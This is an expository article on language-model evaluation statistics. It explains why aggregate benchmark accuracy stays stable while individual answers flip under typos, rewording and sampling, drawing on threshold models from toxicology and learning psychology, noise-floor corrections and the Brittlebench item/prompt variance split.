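# Smooth average performance and unpredictable individual failures in language models

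## A score over many inputs and the outcome on one

Developers usually evaluate a language model by giving it a large set of questions and reporting the share it answers correctly. That share often changes very little when someone alters the questions in ways that should not matter, such as adding typos or rewording them, but the answers to individual questions are much less stable.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a score of 80%. An evaluator changes the prompts slightly, without changing the meaning of any question, and runs the test again. The model scores 80% again, but the outcome is different on 120 questions, with 60 answers going from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right.

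This matters to someone who depends on the answer to one of those 120 questions, but not to someone who only needs the total. We need some exact terms to explain why an average can be so orderly when its parts are not, and what we can still know about a single input, because everyday words like "robust" and "accurate" cover several different quantities.

### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each with a reference answer or an automatic check. Accuracy is the proportion of correct outputs across those questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things this number may measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the set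 contains only some of those questions.

Both are averages, and different patterns of results can produce the same average. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether a logical argument is valid. The table problems differed more from each other than the logic problems did, but results on any one table problem were more consistent. A table problem tended to be reliably easy or reliably hard for a model, while a model was more likely to get the same logic problem right on some attempts and wrong on others.

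### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes how a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) states that this method, called sampling, is the default way deployed models generate text.

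Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. In the form given in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take a model that has to pick one of three options and gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10:

| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
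|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values concentrate them on the likeliest token, and at 0 the software always picks that token. Higher values make the probabilities more even. A low temperature helps when the likeliest token is correct. When a less likely token is correct, a temperature of 0 guarantees a wrong answer, and only some randomness can produce a right one.

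The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, which in theory removes chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to the varying load on the servers that run the model.

### Success probability

Because of sampling, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. It is therefore better to measure the success probability, which is the chance that a given model answers a given input correctly on any one run, with conditions such as the temperature and exact prompt held fixed. Translating a math problem into another language can change its success probability.

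Researchers can't observe a model's probability of answering a question correctly, so they estimate it by running the model several times. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses the share of correct answers among five independent responses per problem. This estimate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a question with a true success probability of one half will come out as all right or all wrong about 6% of the time. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) typically uses 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, which is far more precise but takes far more computation.

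A model's expected accuracy on a benchmark is the average of its chances of answering each question correctly. An expected accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions could mean that the model always gets 800 right and always gets 200 wrong, or that it has an 80% chance of getting each one right. A single run would give about the same score in both cases, but a correct answer in that run would help predict the model's next answer to the same question only in the first case.

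Evaluators normally ask each question in one fixed wording, so they also miss how results vary with wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model succeeds across several wordings with the same meaning. Four models had accuracies within 2.8 percentage points of each other on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the share of problems that each solved under every wording tested differed by up to 11.1 points. A model's success rate across wordings is different from its probability of success on one exact input.

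### Perturbations and their strength

A perturbation is a change to the input that should not affect the correct answer, such as a typo, a rewording or added irrelevant text. Perturbation strength is the size of that change, for example the share of words altered or the length of the added text.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, built a French test around these two ideas. They took 4,200 questions and made two altered versions of each, using one of three kinds of error: missing apostrophes, missing accents, or typos that replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. Strength is the fraction of words modified. The targets for accents and typos were 5% in the light version and 10% in the heavy one. The targets for apostrophes were 2.5% and 5%, because fewer French words contain one that a writer could leave out. The heavy version keeps every edit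 from the light version and adds at least one more, so comparing the two measures the effect of further damage to the same text.

The edits should leave the correct answer the same. But if removing an accent turns one French word into another, the question may have changed, and a different answer would then not be a mistake. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues protected numbers and other essential words from editing, had two language models screen all the questions, and had human annotators review a sample along with the doubtful cases. They replaced four questions as a result.

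One of their examples is a question that requires dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. After light accent removal, the model Qwen3-14B still chose the correct option, 300. When one more accent was removed, it chose a wrong option, although every number in the question was intact.

Some perturbations have no natural measure of strength. For example, when an evaluator replaces the labels on a list of answer options, there is no obvious way to say that one set of labels is twice as strong a change as another.

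### Gains, losses and the two-by-two table

A flip is a change in one input's outcome between two conditions. A flip from correct to incorrect is a loss, and a flip from incorrect to correct is a gain. The net change is gains minus losses. Total flips are gains plus losses. The 1,000-question example looks like this:

| | Correct after | Incorrect after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 740 | 60 (losses) | 800 |
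| **Incorrect before** | 60 (gains) | 140 | 200 |
| **Total after** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two accuracy scores fix only the totals at the edges of the table. The 740 questions in the top left corner count towards both scores, so they drop out when an evaluator subtracts one from the other:

accuracy after − accuracy before = (gains − losses) / number of questions

Any equal numbers of gains and losses would give the same two scores of 80%. The 60 could be as low as 0 or as high as 200, in which case every question the model first got wrong would have become right. Two scores of 80% are therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 400 flips in 1,000 questions. The maximum number of flips is smaller when scores are high. If the model scores 95% both before and after, the maximum is 100.

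*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 problems. Both methods solve the same 7 and fail on the same 4. The newer method solves 8 that the older one misses, and misses 1 that the older one solves. Accuracy rises by 35 percentage points, from 8 out of 20 to 15 out of 20. The net gain of 7 problems is close to the 9 whose outcomes changed, so the score gives a fair picture of the individual changes here.

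A model's score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), Satla and Nagaraj gave 50 reasoning questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then repeated them with different labels on the answer options. The model scored 39 out of 50 both times, but five correct answers became wrong, five wrong answers became correct, and one wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer. When Satla and Nagaraj also changed the order of the options, the model answered only 31 questions correctly in all three versions. They chose this case after collecting the data because it illustrates the point well, so it doesn't show how common such exact cancellation is. Repeating the original prompts also changed four answers, so some of the eleven changes may have had nothing to do with the labels.

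The same arithmetic applies when the two conditions are two different models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a Mistral model with Llama-3-8B on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reading. On 241 questions, only one of the two models was right, and these questions split 121 to 120 between them, so the models were practically indistinguishable by score alone.

The word "flips" comes from work on compression, in which engineers store a model's internal numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models usually scored within 2% of the originals while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Their count excluded changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because free-form answers rarely match word for word and would inflate it. Counting those changes on multiple-choice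 tests would have raised the number of flips by 20 to 40%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, report a similar pattern of offsetting changes when they put irrelevant text in front of questions.

Dutta and colleagues found the near balance of gains and losses odd. Losses should be more common, because most models they tested had more right answers than wrong ones, and because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. They explain the balance by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. It was smaller on average when the model was wrong, so a small disturbance was more likely to swap the two choices. In one compressed version of Llama-2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on the exam-style benchmark MMLU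 changed, against 5.0% of the right ones. This difference makes rough cancellation likely in their setting but doesn't guarantee it elsewhere.

### Smooth, stable and monotone

An evaluator who measures accuracy at several perturbation strengths can plot the results as an aggregate curve: the average score over a dataset against perturbation strength, model size, temperature or some other quantity. People describe such curves as "well behaved" in at least three senses. A smooth curve changes gradually, with no sudden jumps. A stable curve hardly changes at all over the range tested. A monotone curve never reverses direction. These invented scores show how the properties come apart:

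| Accuracy at five increasing strengths | Smooth | Stable | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 77, 74, 71, 68 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80.0, 80.3, 79.8, 80.1, 79.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80, 80, 80, 35, 35 | No | No | Yes |
| 60, 68, 72, 67, 55 | Yes | No | No |

A stable curve is bound to be smooth as well, since it has no room for a jump. No other pairing is automatic.

On the French text, accuracy fell slightly for all six models that Yu and colleagues tested, first from the original to the light version and again from the light version to the heavy one. Qwen3-8B went from 73.96% to 73.18% to 72.17%. The total drop ranged from 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points across the six models. Three measurements per model are too few to show whether accuracy declined gradually between them.

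Stability also depends on the model. *Temperature Fragility* compares thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as the temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.3. Six models lost between 17 and 38 points, and the other seven lost at most 10. Hermes-3 lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, although both come from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

Orly and colleagues plotted success probability against temperature for individual questions. The curves are often smooth but not monotone, and nearly all took one of two shapes. Some start at 1 at temperature 0 and then decline. Others start at 0, rise to a single peak and fall again, because a little randomness lets the model avoid a wrong answer it would otherwise choose, but too much makes a correct answer less likely.

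At temperature 0, ignoring stray variation from servers, the probability that a model answers a given question correctly is either 0 or 1. As the perturbation gets stronger, that probability either stays constant or jumps between the two values. The average over 1,000 such questions changes by 0.1 percentage points each time one of them flips.

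## How averaging turns erratic outcomes into a smooth curve

Average performance can decline gradually even if a language model fails suddenly on each input, as long as the failures happen at different perturbation strengths. The threshold model is the simplest account of this. It assumes that each input has a failure threshold, the perturbation strength at which the language model starts to get that input wrong, and that the language model also gets it wrong at every higher strength.

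Take five questions with thresholds at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12% of words altered:

| Share of words altered | Questions still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 100% |
| 3% | 4 | 80% |
| 6% | 2 | 40% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% |
| 15% | 0 | 0% |

The general rule is:

accuracy at strength s = share of inputs whose threshold is greater than s

The drop in accuracy between two strengths is therefore the share of questions whose thresholds lie between them, and the curve is steepest where thresholds are most concentrated. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 20% of words altered, accuracy falls in a straight line, by 5 points for each extra 1% of words. If most thresholds are near 10%, with fewer on either side, the curve is S-shaped, falling slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In both cases, each question still goes from right to wrong in a single step.

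### Tolerance in toxicology

Toxicologists developed this model in the first half of the twentieth century to analyse tests of poisons and drugs. *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* (Bliss, 1935) starts from the individual lethal dose, the smallest dose that kills a particular animal. A given dose kills every animal whose individual lethal dose is no larger, so the percentage killed is the cumulative percentage of individual lethal doses up to that dose.

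Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, calls the same quantity tolerance and writes the share of a population that responds to a dose D as

P = ∫ f(λ) dλ, from 0 to D

where f(λ) describes how common each tolerance λ is. The share that survives, 1 − P, corresponds to accuracy in a test of a language model. This is still a standard reading of such data: Lutz, Lutz and Andersen describe a curve of incidence against dose as a reflection of differences in individual susceptibility.

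The exact shape of the curve depends on the units. Finney notes that in insecticide tests, a few insects with extremely high tolerances usually make the distribution of tolerances lopsided, and that taking the logarithm of the concentration often makes it symmetrical. He justifies the logarithm only by its convenience. An evaluator of language models can likewise choose to measure damage to a text as a share of words or, for example, as the logarithm of that share. An S-shape on one scale may disappear on another, so it isn't strong evidence about how the individual questions behave.

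Researchers can rarely measure one insect's tolerance, because they can't test it again after it dies. Instead, they give different doses to different batches and infer the distribution of tolerances from the percentage killed in each. A language model is much easier to study because an evaluator can run the same question at every strength as many times as they like, and nothing carries over between runs as long as each starts a new conversation.

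A dose curve can also arise without differences in tolerance, if a higher dose gives every animal the same higher chance of dying. The two explanations can produce identical curves when each animal receives one dose, so distinguishing them requires giving the survivors a second. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* gives the example of a pulse of poison that kills 50 out of 100 fish. After the survivors have fully recovered, an identical pulse would kill another 25 if death is a matter of chance, but none if each fish has a fixed tolerance, because the survivors have already withstood that dose.

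Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, ran experiments of this kind and got mixed results. They exposed the same 40 zebra fish to an anaesthetic five times, a week apart, and timed how long each took to succumb. Lasting differences between the fish explained all but about 28% of the variation. They also exposed mosquitofish to a concentration of salt that killed 56% of them. Many of the survivors died in a second, similar exposure, though hardly any should have if tolerances were fixed. Their survival times showed no statistically significant difference from those of fish whose first exposure had been harmless. The experimenters got the same result with the wood preservative pentachlorophenol.

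Toxicologists still disagree about how to interpret repeated-exposure tests. Sowa and colleagues published one such experiment on beetles in 2024, *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*. Ashauer (2024) replied in *Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”* that either explanation can fit the same data, given different assumptions about how fast the animals clear the poison and repair the damage. In *Rebuttal to Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”*, Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024) maintained that treating death by poisoning as random is a fundamental error. Rerunning a question on a language model is a cleaner test than dosing a beetle twice, because the first run leaves no damage that could affect the second.

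### Group curves in psychology

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with learning curves, which plot performance against practice. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review, traces the objection to group averages to Krechevsky in the 1930s. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, William Estes took up the objection in 1956 and warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve.

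The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* demonstrates this with 100 simulated learners. Each performs at chance (50% correct) until a sudden insight, then improves rapidly in a straight line. The learners improve at similar rates, but the insight comes at very different times. One learner improves almost at once, while another needs 80 trials. Their average starts to rise on the first trial and follows a smooth curve unlike that of any single learner. The simulated results closely resemble those Hayes reported in 1953 for rats learning to distinguish levels of brightness.

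Estes also worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. In these curves, every quantity that varies between individuals either is added on its own or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal axis. For example, people can differ in a, b and c in the quadratic y = a + bx + cx², and their average will still be a quadratic. A threshold doesn't meet this condition because it determines where a step occurs, so an average of steps is generally not a single step.

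The exponential curve y = a + b·e^(−cx) fails the condition too, because c is inside the exponent. Suppose half the items in a memory test lose 50% of their remaining strength every day and the other half lose 10%. Starting from 100, the average falls to 70, then 53, then about 43, which are losses of 30%, 24% and 19%. Forgetting appears to slow down, although every item fades at a constant rate, because the fast-fading items make up less and less of what remains. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) analyses this effect mathematically and builds on an earlier finding that averages of exponentials tend to look like a power function instead. Similarly, an accuracy curve could level off under heavy perturbation because the fragile questions have already failed and mostly sturdy ones remain, even if no question has become sturdier.

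A smooth group average doesn't show whether individuals learn abruptly or gradually. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) found that in several standard conditioning tasks, individual animals' performance typically rose abruptly, often in nearly a single step, while the group averages rose gradually. Harris later fitted curves to individual rats learning to approach a food tray. Their responses often began late, as they would if learning were abrupt, but then increased relatively gradually. A smooth average may therefore come from individual curves that are also smooth, both in rats and in a language model learning to predict single tokens.

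### Three populations with the same scores

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions at four increasing perturbation strengths and scores 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. At least three quite different sets of questions could produce those scores.

With uniform chance, every question has the same success probability, which is 0.9 at the first strength and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 at the next three. Each run is independent of the others.

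With fixed thresholds, the model gets 100 questions wrong at the first strength and starts getting another 100 wrong at each of the next three. Once it gets a question wrong, it keeps getting it wrong at all later strengths. It answers the remaining 600 correctly at every strength.

With fresh failures, running the same altered text again gives the same result, but a new random set of questions fails at each strength. The number of failures rises from 100 at the first strength to 200, 300 and then 400. Something like this could happen at temperature 0 if an evaluator added new random typos to the original text at each strength. Which questions failed would depend on which words the typos hit.

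| | Uniform chance | Fixed thresholds | Fresh failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from first to second strength | About 180 | 100 | About 180 |
| Gains from first to second strength | About 80 | 0 | About 80 |
| Questions right at all four strengths | About 302 | 600 | About 302 |
| Outcomes that change in a rerun at the second strength | About 320 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 180 comes from the 900 questions that are right at the first strength, of which 20% are wrong at the second. Of the 100 that are wrong at first, 80% are then right, which gives 80 gains. The net change is a loss of 100 questions in all three populations. (With uniform chance the two scores would themselves vary a little from run to run.)

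The gap widens as the perturbation gets stronger. With fixed thresholds, there are 100 flips at each increase in strength. In the other two populations, there are about 260 flips at the first increase, 380 at the second and 460 at the third, although accuracy drops by the same 10 points each time.

Comparing outcomes at two strengths distinguishes fixed thresholds from the rest, but it can't distinguish uniform chance from fresh failures, because both have the same expected numbers of gains and losses. To tell those two apart, an evaluator has to rerun the identical inputs at the same strength. At the second strength, a rerun would change about 320 outcomes under uniform chance, 160 in each direction, and none under fresh failures. At the first strength, a rerun would change about 180 outcomes under uniform chance. The 260 flips between the two strengths are only about 10 more than the average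 of 320 and 180, so under uniform chance nearly all of them would have happened without any change in strength.

The three populations have different remedies. With uniform chance at 80%, at least three of five runs on a question will be correct about 94% of the time, so taking a majority vote helps. Repetition doesn't help with the other two, because the same input always produces the same outcome. With fixed thresholds, correcting enough of the typos will restore any answer that was right on the clean text. A different set of typos, even a larger one, might restore the answer with fresh failures.

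Real datasets are likely to mix fixed thresholds with uniform chance. NIST's logic problems, for example, gave less consistent results than its table problems, so they are closer to uniform chance. How an evaluator builds the perturbations also matters. Yu and colleagues kept every edit from their light version in their heavy one, which makes fixed thresholds more plausible than if they had drawn new errors. Even then, a threshold applies only to one sequence of edits. If the same errors are added in a different order, the model may fail the question earlier or later, and an extra edit can always turn a wrong answer into a right one.

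### Why large datasets look steady

In a large dataset, independent changes largely cancel. The usual measure of how much an average varies by chance is its standard error. For the share of correct answers to independent questions it is

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

A single outcome scored as 1 or 0 has a variance of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and averaging over n independent outcomes divides that variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result. At 80% accuracy and 1,000 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of scores would fall within two standard errors, between 77.5% and 82.5%.

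| Independent questions | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points |

The number of flips grows in proportion to the dataset's size, but the typical difference between gains and losses grows only with its square root. In the rerun under uniform chance, 320 outcomes change and the typical net change is about 18 questions, or 1.8 points. With 10,000 questions, 3,200 outcomes would change and the score would typically move by less than 0.6 points. A larger dataset makes the average steadier without making the answer to any one question more dependable.

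The 1.3 points can stand for two different kinds of chance. With uniform chance, it is how much the score varies when an evaluator reruns the same 1,000 questions. With fixed thresholds, a rerun gives exactly the same score, and the 1.3 points describe how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew a different 1,000 questions from the same source. Most datasets involve some of each, and the variance of a single outcome splits accordingly:

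accuracy × (1 − accuracy) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is each question's probability of success. The first term on the right measures chance variation within questions, and is zero when reruns always agree. The second measures variation between questions, and is zero when they all have the same probability of success. At 80% accuracy the two terms always add up to 0.16, so you can't tell from the score alone how much of the uncertainty would show up in a rerun.

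### When the curve is not smooth

Averaging produces a smooth curve only under certain conditions, one of which is having enough inputs. In a test of 20 questions, each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the score by 5 points, and three correct answers turning wrong in a row look like a sudden collapse.

Thresholds also need to be spread out for the curve to be smooth. If 500 out of 1,000 questions have thresholds between 10 and 11% of words altered, accuracy will drop by 50 percentage points over that range. Adding more questions of the same kind won't smooth the curve, because the sharp drop is a real feature of the population. A benchmark built by filling different numbers into one template could easily behave this way.

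A single cause can make many inputs fail together. Finney describes how this happens in insecticide tests. Insects from one brood resemble each other in tolerance, and a change in room temperature between batches can affect every insect in a batch. In the extreme case, all the insects in each batch respond or none do. Several questions about the same passage of text are rather like a brood. If 1,000 questions come in 100 groups of ten, and each group is entirely right or entirely wrong, there are in effect only 100 independent observations. The standard error at 80% is then 4.0 points instead of 1.3. For weaker links within groups of m questions, the variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

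1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. A correlation of just 0.2 in groups of ten raises the standard error from 1.3 to 2.1 points.

A fault in the test can affect the whole dataset at once. For example, added text might push every prompt past the software's maximum length, or a change in format might stop an automatic checker from finding the answers. Accuracy could then drop suddenly, no matter how many questions there are.

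All-or-nothing scoring can also turn a gentle decline into a steep one. Consider tasks of 20 steps that count as correct only if every step is correct, and assume that errors at different steps are independent. The probability of completing a task is then the success rate on one step raised to the power of 20:

| Success rate on one step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 98% | 67% |
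| 97% | 54% |
| 96% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% |

A decline of 4 points on each step becomes a decline of 46 points on the task. The curve is steep but has no jump, and a mixture of short and long tasks would spread the decline out. All-or-nothing scoring can still produce a gentle aggregate curve if the tasks differ enough, as in the threshold model, where every question is either right or wrong.

### What an aggregate curve determines

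The curve shows how many answers are correct at each strength, and therefore the net change between any two strengths. It also limits how many individual answers could have changed between right and wrong. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on 1,000 questions, between 100 and 200 answers changed from right to wrong, and at most 100 changed from wrong to right.

If the accuracy curve rises at any point, there must have been gains, meaning questions that went from wrong to right. A U-shaped curve, in which accuracy falls and then partly recovers, is therefore enough on its own to rule out fixed thresholds. A steady fall doesn't prove that there were no gains, because losses can outnumber gains at every step.

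Many different sets of individual outcomes can produce the same curve. Over four strengths, a question can have any of 16 patterns of right and wrong answers. The four scores and the total number of questions give only five equations for the number of questions with each pattern, so 11 of the 16 counts can vary independently, as long as no count is negative. If each question had a fixed threshold, only five patterns would be possible: right throughout, or wrong from the first, second, third or fourth strength onwards. An evaluator who records each question's outcome at every strength can fill in all 16 counts, but would need reruns to find out whether a given pattern repeats.

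An evaluator who already knows that every question has a fixed threshold can tell from the curve how many thresholds lie between each strength and the next, but not which questions they belong to. For a question picked at random, the best estimate of the chance of success at the second strength is 80% in all three populations. The estimates differ once the evaluator knows whether the answer to that question was right at the first strength. With fixed thresholds, the chance is 89% if the earlier answer was right and zero if it was wrong. With uniform chance or fresh failures, it is 80% either way.

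## Separating chance variation from sensitivity to wording

If a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another, the wording may be responsible, or the answer might have changed even if the evaluator had run the original wording again. One run of each wording can't distinguish these explanations. An evaluator first needs to know how much the answers vary across repeated runs of the same wording.

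### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People call a model's answers unpredictable for at least four reasons:

| Reason | If you rerun the identical input | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The software samples tokens at random | The answer may change | A temperature of 0, or a fixed random seed |
| Supposedly identical runs differ in their arithmetic | The answer may change, even at temperature 0 | Software that always calculates in the same order |
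| The model responds consistently to a detail of the input | The answer stays the same | A model that is less sensitive to that detail |
| The observer has no good way to forecast the answer | Either | More information about the model or the question |

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not prevent differences in the arithmetic.

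The fourth reason depends partly on what the observer knows. If a model gets a question wrong every time, the failure may surprise someone who has never asked it that question, but anyone who has asked a few times can easily predict it.

### Numerical differences at temperature 0

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals in different orders.

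This doesn't explain why the order of addition would change between two runs of the same prompt. Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that the operations a language model uses to generate text add numbers in a fixed order for a given set of requests. It therefore rejected the common explanation that the many processing units on a graphics chip (GPU) cause the change by finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

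The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, changes with how many other people are using the server, and a user can't see or control this. When there are few requests, the software may split each long sum between several processing units to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much differences in hardware and batch size affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. With a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, the score was the same in every setup. On the larger MATH500 benchmark,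 the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

The arithmetic differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but in another, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the model writes a different word, the rest of the text can diverge. The two models trained to write out long reasoning varied more on AIME'24 than the two that weren't. A long answer has more near-ties, and more text that an early change can affect.

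*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that these differences shift the model's probabilities, so they may also affect performance when the temperature is above 0. They can be eliminated. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem, though the solutions so far slow the software down. Repeatability ensures that a near-tie always goes the same way, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct.

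### The noise floor

Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of answering a question correctly. If an evaluator runs the question 20 times, then another 20 times under the same conditions, the two success rates will usually differ. For example, 11 correct answers followed by 8 is a difference of 15 percentage points.

The average size of this difference is the noise floor: the amount of apparent change that chance alone produces. The standard error of a difference between two success rates, each from n runs with success probability p, is

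standard error of the difference = √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is √0.025, or 15.8 points. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the average absolute difference is about 0.8 times the standard error. The noise floor, which is the average difference expected when nothing has changed, is therefore about 13 points.

| Runs in each condition | Average difference when p = 0.5 |
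|---|---|
| 5 | 25 points |
| 20 | 13 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 1,500 | 1.5 points |

The noise floor is lower for questions that a model usually gets right or usually gets wrong. With 20 runs, it is about 7 points when the success probability is 0.9 and zero when the probability is 0 or 1.

Adding more questions doesn't reduce the average change per question that chance produces. With 1,000 questions that all have a success probability of 0.5, the overall score typically changes by less than half a point between two sets of runs, because increases and decreases cancel. The average change per question is still about 13 points, because it ignores the sign of each change. An evaluator could report that the overall score barely changed while scores on individual questions changed by an average of 13 points, and all of this would be due to chance.

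### Why the worst cases mislead

The problem gets worse when an evaluator picks out the most extreme results. Among those 1,000 unchanged questions, the largest apparent drop would be around 50 percentage points, for example from 15 correct answers out of 20 to 5, and would look like a striking example of fragility.

When an evaluator tries many wordings of one question and reports the best and worst results, chance alone can produce a large gap between them. If a model has a 0.5 probability of answering correctly under each of ten wordings, and the evaluator runs each wording 20 times, the highest and lowest success rates will differ by about 34 percentage points on average.

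The simplest correction is to do more runs, but halving the noise floor takes four times as many. Another is to estimate the noise and subtract it. This works best with squared differences, because the average squared difference is the true squared difference plus the square of the standard error. Suppose the average squared difference in the example with 20 runs is 0.040. Chance accounts for 0.025, which leaves 0.015 for real changes. Its square root is 0.12, so the real changes are typically about 12 points. Zhang and colleagues also correct for noise in their study of irrelevant text.

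A null experiment shows how large a gap between wordings chance alone can produce. The evaluator can run the original questions twice and compare the results, or pool the results from both wordings and repeatedly shuffle them into two groups at random. If a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 20 runs with one wording and 6 of 20 with the other, only about 2.6% of shuffles produce a gap at least as large. That is fairly good evidence that wording matters if the question was chosen in advance, but not if it was picked for having the largest gap among 1,000 questions. To test the largest gap, the evaluator has to shuffle the results for all 1,000 questions, record the largest gap each time, and compare the observed gap with those.

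The evaluator can avoid the selection problem by using half of the runs to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop on those questions. A question that looked 50 points worse only by chance will show no drop on average in the second half, while a real drop will remain.

### Item variance and prompt variance in Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in a model's results into an item part, due to the questions, and a prompt part, due to their wording. The model answers many versions of each question, and each answer scores 1 or 0. The variance splits as it does for repeated runs, with prompt versions in place of runs. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, the item part is the variance of p across questions and the prompt part is the average of p(1 − p).

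Two datasets on which a model scores 80% have the same total variance, 0.16, but it can divide between the two parts in opposite ways:

| | Item part | Prompt part | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question right in 80% of versions | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Four fifths of questions always right | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |

A model with 80% accuracy would have a share of 50% if, for example, it got 64% of the questions right in every version, 4% wrong in every version, and each of the remaining 32% right in half of the versions.

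Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, and six models with publicly available weights from the Llama and Qwen families. Their main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. They changed the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces and missing minor words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. They used a language model to check 2,400 questions with the word-level changes most likely to alter the meaning, and it flagged only five as having lost essential information.

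The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some models lost to the most damaging change in each group. All figures here come from the October 2026 version of the study and differ from those in the March version.

| | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
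| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

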